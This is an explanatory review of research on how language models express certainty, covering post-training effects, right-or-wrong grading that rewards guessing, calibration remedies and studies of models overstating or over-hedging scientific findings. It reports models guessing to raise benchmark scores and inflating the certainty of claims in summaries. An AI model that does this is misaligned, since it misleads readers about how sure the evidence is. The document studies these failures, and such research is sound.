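Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find which stage of training introduces the confident wording. They asked exam questions and, in most of the prompts, told the model to express how certain it was. The base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal between the base and chat versions.

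This is the most direct evidence that RLHF changes the wording, but it comes from models released in 2023 or earlier. OpenAI's versions may also have differed in more than one training step. The balance between hedges and boosters matters little if a model rarely uses either, and unless asked to, the nine public models in the study expressed a degree of certainty in only about 5% of answers.

The example answers used in fine-tuning could also teach models to sound confident. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Most markers in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so the true balance of boosters and hedges is uncertain.

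Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 still seems to make models more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used a model's internal probabilities to count one kind of confident error across the Tülu 3 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning raised the count from 63 to 258, or from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers. Boosters can't explain that rise if the dataset had no surplus of them. The answers were about three tokens long, so the result concerns the model's probabilities, not its phrasing.

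GPT-4 also became less well calibrated in post-training, judging by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which RLHF worsened the calibration of internal probabilities but improved that of the confidence models stated as percentages.

Another finding by Ulmer and colleagues favours the pretraining explanation. The more frequent a marker was in ordinary text, such as news, books and Reddit comments, the more frequent it tended to be in the answers of six commercial models (the rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.53). This suggests that post-training leaves much of the vocabulary a model uses to express doubt unchanged. The finding is weaker evidence of how often a model hedges, and the researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on those texts.

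### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also learn overconfidence without human raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know".

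If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest, it scores 60. A second model that knows the same 60 answers but guesses on the other 40, getting ten right, scores 70 despite making 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

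$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, a misprint). The expected score is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 for a guess at 30% confidence and 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for an answer at 80% confidence. The model that guessed on everything would fall from 70 points to −20, and the cautious one would still score 60.

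Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Nature* published a version of their argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Benchmarks affect what developers aim for but don't train models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that they don't directly cause false answers. But when developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, right-or-wrong grading becomes the training signal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even in its wrong answers.

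The argument explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A grader that looks only at the answer gives "It may be Nouakchott" the same score as "It's Nouakchott", so this kind of training gives a model no reason to keep its hedges informative.

### Training models to hedge accurately

One remedy is to judge hedges by their effect on readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write long answers that help people make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. Human forecasts are expensive, so the training used automated substitutes. People's forecasts became better calibrated, and the answers were about as accurate as those of models trained for factual accuracy, or more so. The improvement carried over to science questions, which were outside the training data. However, the method needs questions with known answers, which are rarely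 available for new findings.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, described in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), estimates a model's internal confidence by repeated sampling, adds a hedge of matching strength to its answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. If the model answers six times in ten that evening walks lengthen sleep, a training example might read "Evening walks probably lengthen sleep". The aim is to change how the model expresses its claims without changing how often it makes each one.

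*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) works on finished answers and does not change the model that produced them. It looks up hedges that people would associate with the right level of confidence, then has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

Both methods rely on an estimate of the model's confidence, so they can express only the uncertainty that the model still has. If repeated headlines have made a model confident that evening walks lengthen sleep, all ten of its answers will agree, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning will add no hedge.

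Developers can also change the reward, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. One option is to deduct the Brier score introduced earlier. If a model states confidence *q* and is right with probability *p*, the expected deduction is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%. The calculation requires a number, so applying it to "may" or "probably" requires someone to decide what probability each word stands for.

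Prompting is the easiest remedy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly under default prompts and improve only with explicit instructions or fine-tuning. Deployed models have made modest progress. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a test of whether their wording matches their internal confidence, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

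### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its internal confidence was about 0.8, users could learn what the word meant, even if people use it differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each marker, the study averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

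These averages were fairly reliable within one dataset and less so on others. Predictions of GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, based on its averages, were off by 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on other kinds. The averages for different markers were also close together, so readers could learn little about the model's confidence when it switched from "possibly" to "probably."

Most models seemed to rank their markers consistently across datasets, but largely because they separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out the unhedged sentences. Whether a model hedges may therefore be informative even when its choice of hedge is not. This fits the finding in *Wrong with Confidence* that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones.

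Prompting didn't solve this problem. In earlier work, models used hedges more like people do when the prompt said they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. The new study tried this prompt on four models, and in all four it brought the markers' confidence levels even closer together. All 13 models in the study had been post-trained, so the results can't show whether base models use hedges more consistently.

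### When models hedge too much

Post-training doesn't always make models sound more confident. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant used more hedges than boosters. Ulmer and colleagues found that models almost always expressed uncertainty when told to answer as a citizen addressing a monarch, but many expressed it much less often in a neutral setting. The questions were the same, so the extra caution looks more like deference to the monarch than doubt about the answers.

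*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could put risks into words. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. It had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Models scored higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for putting the phrases in the right order and for using all of them.

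GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the numbers. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The test probably makes the models look worse than they are. The predictions were all fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points, so describing them in similar terms may have been sensible. A model that used only two of the seven phrases also couldn't score above 0.53, however well it ordered them. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

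Attempts to correct overconfidence could also go too far. Fein and colleagues describe a similar overcorrection for length. Older reward models gave long answers higher scores, so developers chose training data to prevent this bias, and several newer models now penalize correct answers for being long. A reward model trained to score hedged answers higher could likewise produce an assistant that writes "may" about well-established facts.

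### How to tell the two explanations apart

The pretraining and post-training explanations predict different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | If pretraining text is the main cause | If post-training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a base model and its assistant version the same questions | The base model already hedges too little | The assistant hedges much less than the base model |
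| Give the same post-training to models pretrained on hedged and unhedged findings | The assistants differ | The assistants are about equally confident |
| Give different post-training to copies of one base model | The assistants are about equally confident | The assistants differ |
| Ask about findings that the news overstated and findings that it reported accurately | The assistant overstates the first group more | The assistant overstates both about equally |

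Researchers can already run the first experiment on open models such as Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from each training stage. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) used such versions to trace the word "wait", which reasoning models write when they reconsider a step, and attributed the habit to the base model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that a different habit, responding to how sure the user sounds, emerged in post-training. In four openly documented model families, the effect was between −4 and +5 points in the base versions, indistinguishable from zero, and between +10 and +28 points after post-training. Hedging could likewise originate in either the base model or post-training.

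How much a base model hedges probably depends on the register of the prompt, so researchers would need to try several kinds of prompt. Otherwise, they might mistake a change of register for the loss of a hedge.

The second and third experiments would show how much each stage contributes, but the second requires pretraining new models. The fourth needs only a finished assistant and a set of findings whose news coverage researchers have already compared with the papers. The two groups of findings would have to be equally well supported. Otherwise, an assistant could sound surer about one group because the evidence for it is stronger.

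## How models change certainty when they rewrite science

A chatbot that summarizes a paper does the work of a press officer or science journalist, so researchers can check its summary against the paper in the same way. In most of these tests, the models stated findings more broadly or firmly than the scientists had. But when asked to prepare a paper for peer review, recent GPT models add doubts that the authors never expressed.

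### Summaries that broaden the finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the first large test. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most covered abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

The test measured how broadly conclusions were stated, not how certain they sounded. Coders labelled a text as generalized if its conclusions included a generic claim, reported a result in the present tense or recommended an action. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose and the 26-week period.

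Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries did. The second column shows results for a plain request, and the third for a request with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Extra generalized summaries per 100, plain request | With the accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
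| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases across the different prompts. The 73% figure understates how often Llama 3.3 broadened restricted conclusions, because only 80 of the abstracts had one and it broadened 73 of them.

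Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with how people who try not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one, but they didn't test the idea. A simpler possible explanation is that the request didn't mention scope. "Dulaglutide is effective" may be an accurate statement about the drug, even though it is broader than the trial's conclusion.

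They also conclude that newer models generalize more. The table supports this within the Llama and Claude families, but when given a plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek generalized less than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The published odds ratios, such as 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 9 for ChatGPT-4o, make the trend look steeper than it is, because the older models also summarized general science abstracts. Of those abstracts, 88% already contained a generalized conclusion, so the older models had fewer chances to add one.

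For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human-written ones. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. In the abstract, they call this "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If half of the human summaries had been generalized, about 83% of the models' would have been, which is less than twice the human rate.

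The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical specialists summarize new research for other specialists. These writers have little reason to make a trial sound exciting, and their summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. Press officers and reporters would probably have done worse, as Wührl and colleagues' ratings of news suggest, so the comparison doesn't show that these models' summaries were less careful than news reports, only that they were less careful than summaries by experts.

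A general reader may not notice all of these changes, because even a shift from past to present tense counted as one. How much they matter also depends on the reader, since Peters and colleagues found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently.

Many of the broadened summaries kept words such as "suggests" and "may", so Peters and Chin-Yee's results can't show whether models make findings sound more certain as well as broader.

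### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues measured the change in certainty itself. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the difference between a source *x<sub>o</sub>* and a model's version *x<sub>M</sub>* is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which this difference isn't zero:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]$$

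*N* is the number of rewrites, and the term in the sum is 1 when certainty changed and 0 when it didn't. If four out of ten rewrites sound more certain than the source, two sound less certain and four sound equally certain, CD is 60%, and the model has raised certainty twice as often as it lowered it.

A text's *c* can't be measured directly, so Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, estimate the difference between the two texts. The model compared them, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and rated on a five-point scale which one presented its main finding more confidently. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two judgements favoured opposite texts, the pair counted as unchanged.

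Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs because scoring one sentence at a time worked badly. Older scorers rated most sentences near the top of the scale, so they could barely distinguish a fairly firm sentence from a very firm one. When Belem and colleagues used Pei and Jurgens's classifiers for the six aspects of certainty to compare sentences, most of the results were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with people's judgements. This is another reason to be careful with large studies of news that rely on automatic scores for single sentences.

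To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed with each other (their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance). The judge's answers correlated with the group's average at 0.47, while a typical person's correlated with the average of the others at 0.34, so the judge is at least as good as one more human rater. But one human rater isn't very reliable on this task, so the percentages are more reliable than any single label.

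### Paraphrases and news-style rewrites

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 findings from SPICED, the collection of matched sentences from papers and news, and asked for either a paraphrase or a sentence in the style of the *New York Times*. They also used 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker, and asked for either a paraphrase or a version a patient could understand.

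| Model | CD, science paraphrase | CD, news style | CD, radiology paraphrase | CD, radiology for patients | Inflations per deflation, science | Inflations per deflation, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
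| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, both on scientific findings and in radiology. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings, but in radiology it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 was balanced on scientific findings and mostly lowered certainty in radiology.

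One source sentence used "These studies provide evidence that" to introduce the claim that growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. In news style, Claude replaced the phrase with "Scientists have discovered that" and Gemini replaced it with "Researchers have discovered that". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that" and generally stayed close to the source's verbs.

Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which one text was clearly more confident, CD in news style fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated it. This result matters more than the size of the original percentages, which depend on what the judge counts as a difference.

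Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern. To check, the researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the firmest less certain. The two groups were the same size, so regression alone shouldn't produce this gap.

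Shortening explains another part of the increase in certainty. A model that cuts words will often cut "may" first, and shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But among news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about half of them.

### Are models worse than journalists?

SPICED also contains journalists' sentences about the same findings. By the same measure, certainty had changed in 23.9% of these, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news-style rewrites. Belem and colleagues call this a check on magnitude rather than a controlled comparison, because the journalists had different information and goals and had not been asked to rewrite individual sentences.

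The comparison also favours the journalists because the researchers kept only pairs that human raters had scored at 4 or more out of 5 for carrying the same information. That removed the news sentences that had strayed furthest from the paper, whereas the models' rewrites went through no such filter. The 23.9% is also much lower than the 60% that Wührl and colleagues found when people rated similar pairs one sentence at a time. To find out which distorts more, researchers would need to give journalists and models the same findings and the same instructions.

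### Larger models, greedy decoding and whole abstracts

Larger models didn't consistently do better. The table gives the results for news style. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Certainty changed | Firmer than the source | Less firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
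| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models distorted certainty less than the smaller ones, mostly because they inflated it less. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the nano version but in the opposite direction, lowering it twice as often as it raised it. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it, so both of the larger GPT models are exceptions to the general bias towards confidence. But when paraphrasing radiology sentences, both raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The full GPT-5.4 made 16.2% of those sentences firmer and only about 3% less firm.

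In these experiments, the models normally chose at random among likely words. With greedy decoding, where a model always takes the most probable next token, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were inflations. We would expect this from the mixture formula for pretraining if firm wording is more common than hedged wording.

Peters and Chin-Yee found the reverse for scope. At a temperature of 0, which also makes a model choose the most probable words, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right. It is too early to recommend either setting for summarizing science.

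Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in each abstract to those in the model's version, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims, a lower rate than for single sentences. But the changes were much more one-sided. All five models, including the two that had been balanced on single findings, inflated certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they deflated it.

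A whole abstract is closer to what people give a chatbot, so these ratios may be the most worrying in the study. They are also less certain, because nobody checked the judge's work on abstracts against human ratings. The method could also miss deleted caveats, because it compares only claims that appear in both texts.

### Instructions that balance the errors

Users could ask a model to keep the certainty of the original. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one at a time, telling the model first to preserve the meaning, then not to make anything up, and then to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the instructions lowered average CD from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

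Only the third instruction made inflations and deflations of certainty about equally common. But about 40% of the rewrites were still either more certain or less certain than their sources, so someone reading a single summary would be only slightly better off. The researchers suggest having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that don't match, but they didn't test this.

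### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, to imitate a finding being retold by a series of people, and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared in the first rewrite, and later ones added little.

Radiology sentences became more certain as models paraphrased them repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share inflated grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while the share deflated stayed flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", though no single step looks like a serious error.

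The radiology sentences may have kept changing because they expressed more uncertainty that rewriting could remove. They contained 4.84 epistemic markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Part of that gap exists because the researchers selected half of the radiology sentences for their markers. Hedges are more common in discussion sections than in the single findings from SPICED, so results from those findings may understate the risk of repeatedly rewriting a discussion section.

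### When GPT models add doubts

Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an October study, tested newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The researchers gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked them to revise the text so it would hold up under peer review.

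Another model then looked for qualifications unsupported by the paragraph the writer had received, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that". It also tracked whether each of the authors' claims survived. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite described it as false, true only in a narrower form, or not shown.

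| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | The same, discussion paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
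| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added at least one unsupported qualification to almost every results paragraph. In one case, readability scores had confirmed that the journal *eLife*'s lay summaries simplify more, but the model wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification."

How often the models added these doubts depended on the prompt. When asked only to polish the text, no model, including GPT-6 Astra, added more of them than the authors had. The doubts were most common when the prompt told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra still reached about 80% of that level when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, asking older models for accuracy had made their conclusions broader. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither request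 for accuracy produced text that matched its source.

Some of the new caution was justified. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. Both classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both students considered supported. The added qualifications were warranted less often. The students checked 60, most of them written by GPT-6 Astra, and both judged 36 to be redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Careful readers learn nothing new from a redundant hedge, much as with the courtesies that Hyland found in human papers.

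Liao and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers, scoring on a ten-point scale, gave higher scores to rewrites that kept their qualifications. Deleting only the qualifying phrases lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. Part of the drop may come from the lost text, since scores fell further when more words were deleted. But four human readers found the reviewer-ready versions of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs harder to read than the polished ones. They also thought the authors sounded less sure, rating their certainty at 3.38 rather than 4.35 on a five-point scale.

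Developers often use models as graders, so these preferences can affect training. The reward models described earlier penalized "I'm not entirely sure" in answers to questions, whereas these reviewers favoured "does not establish" in a paper. A model that learned from both kinds of grader could become blunter in conversation and more evasive in academic prose.

The study therefore only partly counters the evidence that models inflate certainty. GPT-6 Astra can lower certainty further than the authors or the evidence require, so inflation isn't an unavoidable result of training on human text. But the study didn't test summaries for the public, where inflation is the main concern. The finding that polishing adds no defensive hedges isn't evidence against inflation either, because a count of added qualifications doesn't show whether a "may" was removed.

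### Three possible causes

Belem and colleagues propose three explanations for the inflation they measured. The first is that a model might state a finding more firmly because it has already learned that the finding is true. To test this, they asked the models whether they supported or opposed each claim from SPICED and compared the answers with how the rewrite had changed the claim's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to be meaningful.

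The test isn't conclusive, because a model's stated view may not match its internal probability. But the radiology results support the same conclusion. No model could have learned anything about an individual patient's lungs, yet most still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. At least when rewriting, models seem to express more certainty without having become more certain. Belem and colleagues note, though, that radiology had less distortion overall, perhaps because the models had learned fewer stock phrases for it.

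Those stock phrases fit the second explanation, that models learn the conventions of a register in pretraining. Asking for news style increased distortion in all five models, by 5 to 27 percentage points, and several adopted the phrasing of science journalism without being instructed to. This is the study's best evidence that downstream text has shaped how models write about findings.

But register can't be the whole explanation. Plain paraphrases of scientific findings, with no mention of news, changed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Radiologists have well-established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, so a model only imitating their register should have kept a "could be" or replaced it with an equivalent. Instead, repeated paraphrasing gradually removed the doubt. The models also distorted far more than journalists do by the same measure, although the filtered comparison exaggerates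 that gap. If they were reproducing journalists' habits, they should have distorted about as much.

The third explanation is post-training, in which raters or reward models may have scored decisive answers higher. This would account for inflated certainty across unrelated tasks. It would also help explain why models from different developers behave so differently, since developers probably pretrain on much of the same public text but post-train differently. Within the GPT series, unsupported qualifications rose from almost none in GPT-4o to more than one per 100 words in parts of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, which seems too large a change to come from a shift in what people publish online.

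But post-training doesn't always make models raise certainty. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 were also post-trained, and each lowered certainty more often than it raised it in one of the tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training for helpfulness made the models they tested overgeneralize, yet the Claude models, which Anthropic also trains to be helpful, stayed close to the originals. The versions in Liao and colleagues' study also differed in how much they reasoned before answering, so the trend there may not be due to training alone.

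None of the three studies included a base model. Rewriting would be a suitable task for the comparison of base models and finished assistants proposed earlier, as long as the prompt included a few examples to show the base model what to do.

### Model-written text in later corpora

Models now write some of the downstream text that later models will learn from. Estimates of the amount come from programs that detect typical features of model-written text, and they usually include text that a model only lightly edited.

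Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined more than 537,000 corporate press releases. By September 2024, models had generated or substantially modified about 24% of the text in releases distributed by Newswire and about 16% in those distributed by PRNewswire. For United Nations press releases, the figure was nearly 14%. The university and journal releases that carry most science news may differ from these corporate and UN releases.

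The announcement of this study is a small example of how hedges are lost. According to the paper, "up to 24%" of the text in corporate releases was attributable to models. The headline of Cell Press' October 2025 release, *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI now*, keeps a "probably", but the subheading reads "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024". The subheading presents the highest of several estimates as the only one and describes assistance as authorship.

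Newspapers used models less. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, including 16.1% of those on science and technology and 11.7% of those on health. The overall rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. Training data drawn from many local news sites would therefore contain more machine-written science than data drawn mainly from national papers.

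Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was lower on government and university sites, and 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains. Developers who give more weight to such sites would collect less of this text.

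A finding can also pass through two models without any retraining, when a chatbot summarizes an AI-generated page. The chatbot is then rewriting a model's text, as in Belem and colleagues' chains. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), which used a set of test questions, the share of pages cited by ChatGPT that a detector classed as AI-generated rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June.

A rough calculation shows how far repeated rewriting could change a corpus. Suppose half of all statements about new findings are tentative, and each rewrite makes 30% of the tentative ones firm and 10% of the firm ones tentative. (These rates are invented.) If models rewrote everything, the tentative share would fall to 40% after one round and 34% after two, and it would settle at 25%, where the two kinds of change cancel out. Now suppose models rewrite only a share *a* of each new corpus from the previous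 one, and people write the rest as tentatively as before. The tentative share *h* then settles where

$$h = 0.5(1-a) + a(0.6h + 0.1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{0.5 - 0.4a}{1 - 0.6a}$$

*h* is about 47% when a quarter of the text is rewritten, barely below where it started, and about 36% when three quarters is rewritten. As long as people keep writing most of the text and keep hedging as they do now, the loop alone should have only a modest effect.

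The calculation assumes that models keep dropping hedges at the same rate. If models trained on firmer text dropped them more often, *h* would fall further with each round. That is a reasonable inference from how pretraining works, but the studies described here didn't measure it. The effect would probably appear first in health and technology stories, which already contain more machine-written text than most news.

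Scientific papers could gain hedges, many of them redundant, if authors use models such as GPT-6 Astra to prepare them for review. Later corpora would then mix these papers with popular accounts that contain fewer hedges. For a model trained on that mixture, "may" would be a less reliable sign of what scientists doubt.
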